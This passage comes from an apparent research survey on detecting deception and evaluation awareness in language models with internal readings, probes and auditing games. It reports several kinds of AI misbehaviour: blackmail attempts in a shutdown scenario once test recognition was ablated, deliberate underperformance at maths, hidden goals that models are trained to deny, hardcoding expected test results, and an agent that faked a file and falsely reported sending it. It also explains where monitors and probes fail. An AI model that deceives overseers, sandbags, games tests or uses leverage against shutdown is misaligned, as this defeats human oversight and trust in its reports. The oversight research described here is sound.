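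Overseers can also compare a reading with behavioural measures. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, counts how often models mention a test unprompted, and separately measures how well they can tell tests from real use when prompted to. The NLA is supposed to detect whether a model suspected a test while it was working. A good score on the second measure doesn't establish that, because the model may have put together clues only when prompted that it had ignored earlier.

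Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that their measure and the model's belief move in the same direction. They don't claim that the measure is calibrated, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. An overseer can use it to compare how artificial two versions of a test look to the model, as long as the transcripts are similar in length and sampled in the same way.

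### Removing the recognition of a test

The strongest evidence that evaluation awareness affects behaviour comes from an ablation experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In the paper's version of the blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has access to a company's email and learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to decommission the model that day. Before the model had written anything, the J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, and "survival" and "shutdown" at the news of the decommissioning.

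Gurnee and colleagues ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each. Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of the 180 runs. In 71% of the runs, it also said that the scenario was a test, so the absence of blackmail could reflect good values, recognition of the test, or both.

The researchers listed 28 tokens that clearly indicate artificiality, such as "fictional", "simulation", "benchmark" and "mock". All of them had appeared among the lens's top 20 words somewhere in the six prompts. The researchers then removed the J-lens directions for these tokens from the model's middle layers at every position and ran the prompts again. The share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test dropped from 71% to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, about 7%.

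If the ablation had made no difference, the 13 attempts would all fall among the ablated runs by chance about one time in 10,000. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because runs of the same prompt aren't fully independent.

The drop in stated awareness doesn't by itself show that the model became less suspicious. J-lens directions make the model more likely to say particular words, so removing the one for "simulation" could keep the model from saying "simulation" whatever it suspects. Gurnee and colleagues saw this effect in a separate experiment with country names, where ablating a concept in the later of these layers made the model less likely to name it. This effect can't explain the blackmail attempts, because nothing on the list concerns blackmail and suppressing the word "fictional" gives a model no obvious reason to threaten anyone.

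The original 0 out of 180 therefore describes how Sonnet 4.5 behaves when it usually recognises the test, and an overseer can't assume the same rate in situations the model takes to be real. Still, the model declined in 167 of the 180 ablated runs, mostly on the grounds that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation, so recognising the test was evidently not the only cause of its good behaviour.

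### Is the ablated model still a fair guide?

A sceptic could reply that the ablation damaged the model. Ordinary text never produces activations with 28 directions missing at every position, and a model in that state may do things it otherwise never would. The list also includes fragments like "fals" and "hypoth". Removing those might make the model worse at considering that a claim is false or thinking through a hypothetical, and poorer judgement could lead to blackmail even if what the model believes about the test stayed the same.

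There is some evidence that the ablation did not damage the model generally. In the published excerpts, the ablated model reasons coherently about the shutdown as a real threat, and in most runs it still gives sensible moral reasons for declining. Gurnee and colleagues also note that the result matches earlier findings that evaluation awareness inhibits misaligned behaviour.

But the published comparison is between ablated and untouched runs, so it can't show whether the effect came from removing these particular directions or would follow from removing any 28. The experiment with country names, in which the model had to name a country other than the one a sentence implied, had a better control. Ablating the implied country's direction in the earlier of these layers made the model fail about five times as often, while an equally large change to another country's direction made only a slight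 difference. A similar control for the blackmail test would be to remove 28 directions of similar strength that are unrelated to testing, then count the blackmail attempts.

Testing the model in a more realistic scenario would answer the objection more directly, because it would not alter the activations. If blackmail also became more common there as stated awareness fell, damage would be a much less plausible explanation. Until someone tries this, the 7% is good evidence that the clean record depended partly on recognising the test, but not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail a real executive.

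### Why labelled lies are hard to get

Researchers can make an input more or less like a test, but strategic deception is harder to arrange. Smith and colleagues define it as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. To measure how well an instrument detects it, researchers need some transcripts in which the model was certainly being strategically deceptive and others in which it certainly wasn't. Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks such transcripts.

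Checking a reading is difficult partly because a reflex can look like a strategy. A dog that whines at the door and then runs off to play has misled its owner, but it may have learned only that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications under a reward that favoured certain nationalities and a penalty for mentioning nationality. It began to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not catch. The model might have planned the concealment or picked up a habit of harsher wording, and the summaries would look the same either way. To tell the difference, researchers have to change the circumstances, as the dog's owner might by acting sceptical to see whether it keeps whining. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) likewise advises evaluators to vary incentives and oversight.

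Labeling a response as a lie can also be a mistake when the response is part of a story. Developers train assistants to be honest, so researchers often use fictional scenarios to get them to lie. In one prompt from the benchmark MASK, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false assurance and described its own ramrod posture, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Recognizing a prompt as artificial undermines safety tests, and it also undermines the labels, because a model that knows it is writing fiction may not be trying to deceive anyone.

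Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and Gemini held to the claim so firmly that they think it came to believe it. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake and not the lie about identity that such a prompt seems to produce.

Research on human lying has a similar weakness. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026), a meta-analysis of software that detects lies from people's words, found that about a quarter of reports had inferred who was lying from plausible or unreliable criteria. It estimates that unverifiable ground truth may inflate reported accuracy by 5.7 percentage points.

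### Two later attempts at verified lies

One way to avoid the question of intent is to look for statements the model believes to be false. Smith and colleagues considered this approach but warned that someone would still have to establish what the model believes. Two teams worked on this problem in 2026.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute trained 13 model organisms that each mention a hidden belief or behaviour in their written reasoning, then deny it in their answer. One believes that the user is female. If asked, it denies knowing the user's gender, but it translates "I went to the bakery" into French with the feminine "allée". The researchers discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. When they tested some of the organisms on unfamiliar questions, those built on the newer of two Qwen models and trained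 to hold a belief about the user's gender acted on it 78% of the time.

They then scored four lie detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. On models that had only been told to lie, two probes and a classifier based on answer probabilities scored between 0.81 and 0.85. On the trained organisms they scored between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Badly placed thresholds caused some of this drop. One probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.52 but an AUROC of 0.75, so it still tended to rank lies above honest answers.

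A language model that read the written reasoning did much better, at 0.82. Cooney and colleagues explain that their method favoured this model, because they had used the same reasoning to verify the lies. They see this circularity as general, because proving that a model believes something other than what it says is a way of detecting the lie. A test set of proven lies therefore leaves out any lie that nobody can yet detect.

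Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, give explicit rules for when a model counts as believing something. Any one of three kinds of evidence is enough:

- the preceding text clearly establishes the fact;
- the model asserts the fact once someone removes a pressure to deny it;
- the model could not have done well in training without learning the fact.

Researchers trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts in which the text or common knowledge was enough to identify a lie, and tested them on lies that can't be identified from the text. In the most informative comparison, two model organisms deny the same hidden goal, but only one of them has it. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts look alike, so a probe can't identify the false denial from the wording. The probe separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 0.995.

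That removes the format problem that affects probes for evaluation awareness, but the probe might still be responding to the model's familiarity with the subject, which also comes from training it to pursue a goal. Another organism helps to test this. It secretly promotes a fictional cloud provider, but only to users whom the system prompt marks as enterprise customers. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to those users, but only 2% of its denials of the same goal to free users, with whom it behaves normally. If the probe were responding to familiarity, it should have flagged denials to both groups. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, one that doesn't believe it has the goal.

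The AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00 for five of the eight organisms and just above 0.80 for two that hid a belief about the user's gender. The test set had the circularity that Cooney and colleagues describe, because it included only lies that a monitor had also flagged in the model's reasoning.

The probe's AUROC was only 0.63 on the eighth organism, which deliberately underperforms at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues blame the label, arguing that when asked, this model may not believe that it underperforms. The AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. Cooney and colleagues, who built the organism, had found that their maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions. Both accounts could be true if the belief is active while the model does maths and inactive when it talks about itself. It is also possible that the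 model was lying and the probe missed it.

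## How much do internal readings add to questioning and testing the model?

Suppose an auditor reads a model's activations, finds the concept "chocolate" where nobody has mentioned it, and correctly reports that the model adds chocolate to recipes. Anyone could have discovered this by asking the model for a few recipes. To show that an interpretability tool adds information, researchers have to compare an auditor who has it with an equally capable one who can only question the model and test its behaviour.

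Many evaluations of interpretability tools don't control for information that plain questioning would have brought out anyway, so the tools can get credit for it. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder.

### The most a reading can add

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any instrument can help. Suppose an auditor wants to predict a model's yes-or-no answer *Y* to a new input *X*. The auditor already has *D*, a record of earlier inputs and answers, and *V*, whatever explanation the model gives for them. *W* is the output of an instrument. If Acc is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the evidence in brackets, then

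Acc(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

Here *I* is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the reading reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows the rest. Its unit is the nat, and the result of a fair coin toss is worth about 0.69 nats. In words, the gain in accuracy is at most the square root of half the new information in the reading. A gain of 5 percentage points therefore needs

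*I* ≥ 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats

That is less than 1% of the information in a fair coin toss. The limit holds because a reading can improve the best guess only by changing the probability of "yes", and Pinsker's inequality, a standard theorem, restricts how far a given amount of information can move a probability. A reading can come very close to this limit. If two answers are equally likely and a reading always makes one of them 55% likely, accuracy rises by 5 points and the reading supplies 0.00501 nats.

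So a modest gain takes very little new information. The formula is most useful when *I* is zero. If the model's own explanation already determines every answer, even a perfect instrument can't improve on it. But this limit applies to the best possible predictor. Real auditors overlook things, so an instrument can help them by pointing out something already in the record. They may also fail to use new information that the instrument supplies.

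### Models that explain themselves and models that don't

To measure the gain in practice, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 model organisms from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Each one takes ten labelled facts about a case and outputs yes or no. The cases concern whether to buy a car, choose a film or violate a safety policy. A hidden rule based on one to four of the facts determines the answer. In a safety-policy case, for example, the answer might be yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

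A third of the models learned to explain their true rule, and another third learned only to answer. The rest learned to give a confident explanation that cited none of the facts they used.

The auditor, a pair of language models, received ten random inputs with the tested model's answers and, in most conditions, one tool's output on the same inputs. GPT-5.1 worked out a rule from this evidence, and GPT-4.1 applied it to 90 further inputs. The researchers used prefilling as a form of questioning. They started the tested model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and recorded how it continued.

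The table gives the percentage of the further answers that the auditor predicted correctly.

| Evidence besides the ten answers | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Prefilling | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
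| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points. The gradient methods estimate how much a slight change to each part of the input would change the model's preference for yes over no. RelP is a refined gradient method that Arora and colleagues also used to find circuits of neurons.

When the models explained themselves truthfully, prefilling did best. RelP still beat the ten answers alone by about 6 points, so it added real information, but the overseer could have learned more by asking the models. An evaluation that used only these models and left out prefilling would have made RelP look much more necessary than it was.

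When the models gave no explanation or a false one, the gradient methods gained roughly 3 to 5 points over the answers alone. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain in any condition. On the models with false explanations, prefilling did slightly worse than the answers alone because the auditor sometimes accepted those explanations. The auditor named decoy facts in 21.8% of cases, compared with 15.2% expected by chance.

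RelP helped more when the auditor had fewer answers to work from. With three answers instead of ten, it put the auditor about 10 points ahead on models without truthful explanations. On the hardest rules, which used four facts, every method scored close to 60% or below. RelP still helped the auditor identify which facts mattered, raising its score for naming them to 57 out of 100, from 34 with the answers alone. The auditor mostly failed to recover the thresholds and how the facts combined.

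A conventional program with no access to the model's internals searched for decision trees consistent with the ten answers and took a majority vote among them. It scored 77.1% on the models without explanations and 78.5% on those with false ones, close to RelP's scores. The program's task was easier because it was designed for rules that were decision trees. Even so, its scores suggest that part of RelP's advantage came from making up for the auditor's weak reasoning about the answers it already had.

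### Why most of the tools didn't help

For 80 of the car-buying models, Zhong and colleagues calculated the score each tool gave each fact. They then measured how much of the variation in scores came from which fact was scored, its value, and whether the hidden rule used it.

Whether the rule used the fact accounted for an extra 56% of the variation for RelP, 19% for plain gradients and only 2% for the logit lens. For the logit lens, the identity of the fact accounted for 47%. The logit lens thus mainly reflects that the model is reading about, say, the car's colour, which is true of every input and doesn't help predict the decision. Gradients estimate whether the output depends on the colour.

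The logit lens gave accurate evidence that the models represented each fact, but the auditor needed to know which facts the models used. Choosing SAE features by their gradients, an attempt to combine the approaches, gave almost no information about the rule. Zhong and colleagues suggest that SAE features don't divide up the gradient well.

An AI research agent, Claude Code, also searched for a better auditor. It tried 78 variants over about 25 hours but improved accuracy by only 1 or 2 points over RelP and found no new kind of signal. The main comparison did not include the Jacobian lens or NLAs.

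### Auditing games

The auditor in these experiments knew that each model had a simple rule and only had to identify it. Overseers usually don't know what they are looking for. In an auditing game, auditors get a model with a planted flaw and have to discover what the flaw is.

Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with their model that secretly exploits the biases of reward models. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. The teams used SAEs along with other techniques, and did not succeed by reading activations alone. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier success at auditing this model relied crucially on access to its training data. With four teams each using several techniques, we can't tell how much any one technique contributed. Taylor and colleagues organised another game that year, in which black-box access was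 not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

People can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, to audit their 56 models. These were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned their hidden behaviours from either demonstrations or documents. The researchers had also trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The first used answers rewritten to remove the confession. The second, KTO, also penalised the original confessions and made the models more secretive.

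The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The best tools needed no access to internals. One had the model continue raw text outside the chat format, another had it write the user's next message, and a third prefilled the start of its reply. When the agent operated these tools itself, it did no better than with chat alone. With scaffolding, in which a second model wrote many varied prompts for the tool and returned all the results, success rose to 58.0% for text continuation, 53.2% for user messages and 51.6% for prefilling. The techniques were the same, so the improvement came from using them more widely and with better prompts.

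The white-box tools were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Their value depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

- On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%.
- On models trained on demonstrations, also with the weaker training, success stayed at about 34%.
- On models with KTO training, they lowered success by 3.5 points after documents and 3.8 after demonstrations.

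White-box tools helped in individual cases. Some models were sceptical about AI regulation only when users discussed specific laws. On one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs, whose features pointed it towards AI governance. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, but in 15 with scaffolded prefilling and 15 with text continuation. Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find it. When the model had to write user messages, it revealed the behaviour by producing users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

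Sometimes a white-box tool supplied the right evidence and the agent failed to use it. On a model that cheats by writing a program's expected test results directly into its code, SAE features referred to competitive programming and its input formats, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking for this cheating. Models steered towards honesty, by contrast, often reported faults they didn't have. The agent pursued these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

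These comparisons somewhat favour the black-box tools. For SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles, the researchers recorded activations on 50 generic prompts, whereas the scaffolded tools generated new prompts and could follow a hint from the agent. A model that treats Anthropic researchers differently may not represent Anthropic while it reads a generic prompt, in which case tools that read those activations would have nothing to find. The success rates also don't penalise wrong guesses. An overseer who received the agent's ten guesses would still have to work out which one was right.

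### An audit with written descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the model that Marks and colleagues had built and gave an auditing agent an NLA, which describes activations in prose. They ran the agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it lacked information about the original game. The agent could also talk to the model and, in some conditions, use an SAE or search training data.

To win, the agent had to establish that the model had learned that its biases were a documented weakness of reward models, not just list its odd habits. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, applied the NLA to the reply and found a description of the habit as an instance of "known reward model biases".

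Agents with the NLA could find this root cause without access to the model's training data, which agents with earlier tools had not been able to do reliably. The NLA also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. The SAE didn't help in either condition. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias.

In a third condition, agents could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents about the biases. They often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once, so the NLA gave no benefit. Agents who could search everything did worse, because they expected the fault to come from later training and mostly looked there. An internal reading therefore helps more when an overseer doesn't have the training data or doesn't know where to look in it.

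The NLA's success in this experiment depends partly on what counts as finding the cause. An earlier version of the grading rubric gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, so the researchers added a clause to credit it, which is reasonable. They then adjusted the rubric until it agreed with their own grading of 22 reports. The choice of layer also mattered. An NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, while NLAs trained on layers two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but not the idea that connected them. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of biases the agents found.

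The NLA itself may also introduce the elicitation confounder. The researchers trained it on generic text, but its verbalizer began as a copy of the flawed model, so it already contained knowledge of the invented documents. They think NLA training drew out that knowledge. If so, some of the benefit may come from retraining a copy of the model to talk more freely, and a copy retrained to describe ordinary text might reveal some of the same things without reading any activations. That would make it much harder to claim that the information came from a particular activation, though it would hardly matter to an overseer who only wants to find the flaw.

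### How planting the flaw changes the result

All of these games use planted flaws, and how researchers plant a flaw can determine whether an instrument finds it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in two small open models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

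They planted each quirk in seven ways. For six, they trained a finished model on demonstrations, documents, or pairs of answers with one marked as preferred (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. For the seventh, which was more realistic, they repeated a stage of OLMo's original training with part of its data modified to favour the quirk.

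A quirk that appears more often might be easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until the versions showed it about equally often. Then they applied activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. For the oracles, they used prompts unrelated to the quirk, and an agent that hadn't been told what the quirk was tried to identify it from the oracles' answers.

The results varied widely between versions of the same quirk. No training method consistently produced the models that were easiest to read, because the ranking changed with the quirk, the underlying model and the instrument. The realistic method usually gave some of the lowest scores for activation oracles and steering. Adding unrelated data, which researchers had expected to hide a quirk, did so inconsistently. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it substantially lowered accuracy in two,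 raised it in two and made little difference in four. Chance variation in training doesn't seem to explain these differences, since retraining the cake-baking models with the data in a different order gave similar scores.

The largest drop came when the researchers added a distillation step, in which they trained a clean model on the answers of a teacher model that already had the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original organisms and 16.3% in the distilled ones, although both showed it about equally often. The figure for distilled organisms was only 5.6% when the teacher had learned from preference pairs. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training data was written in an unnatural style that left a recognisable mark on the model. The distilled model was trained only on answers in its teacher's ordinary style, so it learned the quirk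 without the mark.

The best results also depended on having the original, quirk-free model, because the researchers could subtract its activations from those of the altered model to isolate what the training had changed. A developer may have earlier versions of a frontier model, but often has none that differs only in lacking the flaw.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that training can also damage the organism. They re-examined 80 of the models that Zhong and colleagues had trained without explanations. These models scored about 86% as well as the original Gemma in ordinary conversation, but only 47% on a measure of how closely their written reasoning resembled the original's. In the example they show, the model had learned to answer with a single word and gave no reason even when asked for one, which is quite different from concealing a reason.

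When Wang and colleagues retrained these models with DPO to follow the same rules, much of the damage disappeared. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most, so some of its failure in the original test may have come from damage to the models rather than from the lens. Across 19 of the cake, food and submarine models, the lens also found quirks more easily in those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Crude training can therefore make flaws easier to detect with one tool while making another tool less informative.

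They also propose a way to limit the damage, by averaging the weights of the altered model and the original:

*W*organism = (1 − *q*) *W*original + *q* *W*altered

A *q* of 1 keeps the full effect of training, and a *q* of 0 restores the original model. In one model organism, a *q* of 0.8 preserved the planted behaviour and moved the model's other abilities back towards the original's.

Wang and colleagues planted biases in versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that answers medical questions. Some versions chose lower doses for Asian patients, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and others gave women a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis. An auditing agent saw ten of a version's answers and could then question it, with or without a white-box tool. The Jacobian lens, SAEs and honesty steering all helped the agent on the race bias, but honesty steering made it do worse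 on the age bias.

Questioning also worked much better on some organisms than others. It succeeded most often where the model's written reasoning openly mentioned the bias (rank correlation 0.79). This supports Zhong and colleagues' argument, because internal readings can add the most where the model's own explanation omits the cause.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Real flaws may not resemble planted ones, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for behaviours that had arisen naturally. They ran several models on real user conversations, sampled 30 replies to each prompt, and had an AI investigator pick out an unexpected behaviour. The investigator then edited the prompt in various ways, sampled new replies and measured whether the behaviour became more or less common.

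In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain some animation code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 replies, Gemma said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the code returns 2 to 11. When the investigator changed only the parameter names, to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 replies, so the original names had apparently caused it.

Karvonen and colleagues used such experiments to ask a second agent whether a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. They counted an edit as making a difference if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as making none if it changed the frequency by 15 points or less. The agent always saw the original conversation, and in some conditions it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times.

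None of the three tools improved Claude Opus 4.8's predictions, on Gemma or on the smaller Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and after another AI model spent a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool. This is striking because the team includes researchers who developed activation oracles and NLAs.

The agent took the readings into account, and some of them helped, for example by revealing an association that the target model had memorised. But misleading readings, and readings that lacked the relevant information, cancelled out these gains. When an edit changed the behaviour, the readings almost always mentioned both the feature that the edit removed and the behaviour. However, the NLA's output described one as causing the other in only 0.6% of these cases. An overseer could have learned from the readings that Gemma was representing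 "max" and "min" and describing a range, but not that the names had caused the mistake.

Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why the same instruments did well on planted flaws. Narrow training often makes a model represent something unrelated to the conversation, such as a secret word or a reward model, so an agent can succeed by looking for whatever is out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually part of the prompt, so it doesn't stand out from everything else the model is reading.

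The test has its own bias, because it includes only behaviours that someone could explain by editing the prompt. An overseer could answer every question in it by running the edit, and a whole investigation costs only a dollar or two. The researchers barred the agent from intervening on the model, since that would amount to running the experiment, and nobody knows the highest score possible without running it. If the conversation already contains nearly everything that helps predict the answer, *I* in the formula is close to zero and no instrument could have done much better.

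The experiments also show that questioning is limited, because an overseer can't assume that a model is the best authority on why it did something. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and the models became considerably better at it. But a different model trained on the same data predicted those changes just as well, so the trained models showed no sign of using knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacked.

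### What sceptics and defenders conclude

Sceptics can point out that the best tools in Sheshadri and colleagues' games were black-box, that most of the instruments Zhong and colleagues tried added nothing reliable, and that none of three instruments helped with natural behaviours. The planted flaws where white-box tools succeeded may also have been unusually easy to read. On this view, an overseer with limited time should start with more varied prompts and experiments that change one thing at a time.

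A common reply is that instruments are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which the overseer then checks in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behaviour, including the Russian replies to English prompts. They report that in each case Claude Opus could have guessed the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

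That weakens the reply but doesn't refute it, because researchers would still have to choose among several plausible guesses. In the Russian case, the NLA's descriptions gave the researchers a reason to look for one particular fault in the training data, which they then found.

Defenders of internal readings argue that questioning is least reliable when the model has something to hide. They can cite the models with false explanations, where prefilling misled the auditor and gradients helped, and the NLA audit that succeeded without training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that an auditor who asks a follow-up question relies on the model to report honestly, whereas training rewards an NLA for describing the activation. They suggest that an NLA's descriptions might therefore be honest even when the model would lie, but their audits don't directly compare NLAs with follow-up questions.

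In Sheshadri and colleagues' games, white-box tools did not do comparatively well on the most secretive models, although they should have if their defenders are right. On models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO, average success across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Questioning no longer worked well on these models, and the internal readings did not make up for it. The generic prompts may have been at fault, or a more capable investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might have used the evidence better. For now, the claim that white-box tools work where questioning fails has good support only for gradient methods on small models with simple rules, and for an NLA on one well-studied model organism.

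Most of these comparisons gave the auditor readings to interpret. But the best evidence about what a model uses comes from changing its internals, as Gurnee and colleagues did in the blackmail test. Nobody has yet measured, in a controlled comparison, how much better an auditor would do with such interventions than by only rewriting the scenario to look more real.

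## Can a clean reading show that something is absent?

An auditor who finds a hidden aim in a model needs only one convincing example. An auditor who finds nothing has to argue that the search would have found the aim if the model had one. This is harder, because a reading can come back clean for reasons other than absence:

- The instrument can't express the aim. The Jacobian lens, for example, has no direction for "blackmail", which takes more than one token.
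- Nobody pointed the instrument at the right layer or position. A probe that read only the last token missed what Nemotron's middle layers held at other tokens.
- The inputs didn't bring the aim out. A model that promotes a product only to business customers may show nothing unusual to anyone else.

These gaps compound. Suppose an audit has an 80% chance of using an instrument that can express the aim, an 80% chance of reading the right place, and a 50% chance of including an input that brings the aim out. If the instrument notices the aim 95% of the time when all of that goes well, the audit as a whole detects it with probability

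0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.95 ≈ 0.30

A benchmark mostly measures the 95%, because its designers know where to look and choose inputs that show the behaviour. An overseer who applied the benchmark's figure to the whole audit would overestimate the audit's power by a factor of three.

### What alarms and clean readings are worth

Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of cases with condition X in which the instrument raises an alarm. Let *f* be the false alarm rate, the share of cases without X in which it does the same. Bayes' rule then gives

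odds of X after an alarm = odds before × *d* / *f*

odds of X after a clean reading = odds before × (1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*)

If 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain X, an instrument with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would flag 95 of those 100 and 999 of the other 99,900. About 9% of the flagged transcripts (95 of 1,094) would contain X. The instrument is still useful, because a reviewer who reads only the flagged transcripts, about 1% of the total, will see almost all of those that contain X.

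A clean reading from this instrument multiplies the odds of X by 0.05 / 0.99, or about 0.05. If the instrument detects X only 30% of the time, as in the audit above, the factor is 0.70 / 0.99, or about 0.7. An overseer who thought X was 50% likely would lower that estimate to 5% after a clean reading from the better instrument, but only to 41% after one from the weaker instrument.

An alarm from the weaker instrument still multiplies the odds by 30. "We found X" is usually a stronger result than "we found no sign of X" because an alarm can be strong evidence even from an instrument that misses most cases, as long as it rarely raises false alarms. A low false alarm rate adds almost no weight to that instrument's clean readings.

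Published detection rates for deception probes vary widely. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports a reproduction of a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built for Llama 3.3 70B. The reproduced probe detected 86.7% of deceptive responses on a set of role-playing prompts, at a false alarm rate of 1%.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test, in which AI agents did everyday tasks under pressure. In one task, an agent couldn't forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable, so it wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename and reported that it had sent the label. The researchers replayed such transcripts through a smaller open model and trained probes on that model's activations. One probe had an AUROC of 0.979 but detected only 18.9% of deceptive cases at a 1% false-alarm rate and 56.8%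 at 2%. AUROC can be high despite this because it averages over every possible threshold, including many that would produce too many false alarms for an overseer to handle. The probe also read only the smaller model's activations, so it had no access to what the original agent represented.

The table adds Hollinsworth and colleagues' results for the model organism that promotes a cloud provider only to enterprise customers, at a threshold that gives 2% false alarms.

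| Test | Detection | False alarms | An alarm multiplies the odds by | A clean reading multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing prompts | 86.7% | 1% | 87 | 0.13 |
| Agents under pressure | 18.9% | 1% | 19 | 0.82 |
| Agents under pressure | 56.8% | 2% | 28 | 0.44 |
| Hidden goal, enterprise customers | 94% | 2% | 47 | 0.06 |
| Hidden goal, free users | 2% | 2% | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the probe flags denials of the real goal no more often than it flags honest answers. An auditor who posed as a free user and got a clean reading would learn nothing about how the model treats enterprise customers, even though the same probe works very well in conversations with them.

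Repeating a reading helps only with some kinds of failure. Suppose there is a chance *b* that the instrument is blind to the form X takes in this model, in which case it raises only false alarms. If other errors are independent, *n* clean readings multiply the odds of X by

*b* + (1 − *b*) × [(1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*)]ⁿ

With *b* at 20%, *d* at 30% and *f* at 1%, one clean reading gives a factor of 0.77 and ten give 0.22. A thousand more can't bring it below 0.2, because repeating the reading doesn't help if the instrument is blind. At that point the overseer would gain more from an instrument that works differently.

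### When a detection rate doesn't carry over

All of this assumes the overseer knows *d*. A published rate describes the mixture of cases in one test set, and the cases that matter may be the ones the detector handles worst. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for a lie detector on two Llama models, but these figures combine lies the models were instructed to tell with lies they told spontaneously. The detector identified the instructed lies almost perfectly but could barely tell the spontaneous ones from the truth. The combined figures would badly mislead an overseer worried about a model that lies on its own initiative.

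A detector can also track something that merely accompanied lying in its training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on three models playing characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, with 8,916 responses in total. In the most demanding version, the model gave both true and false answers under the same character's instructions, so a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the character, and many of the probes failed.

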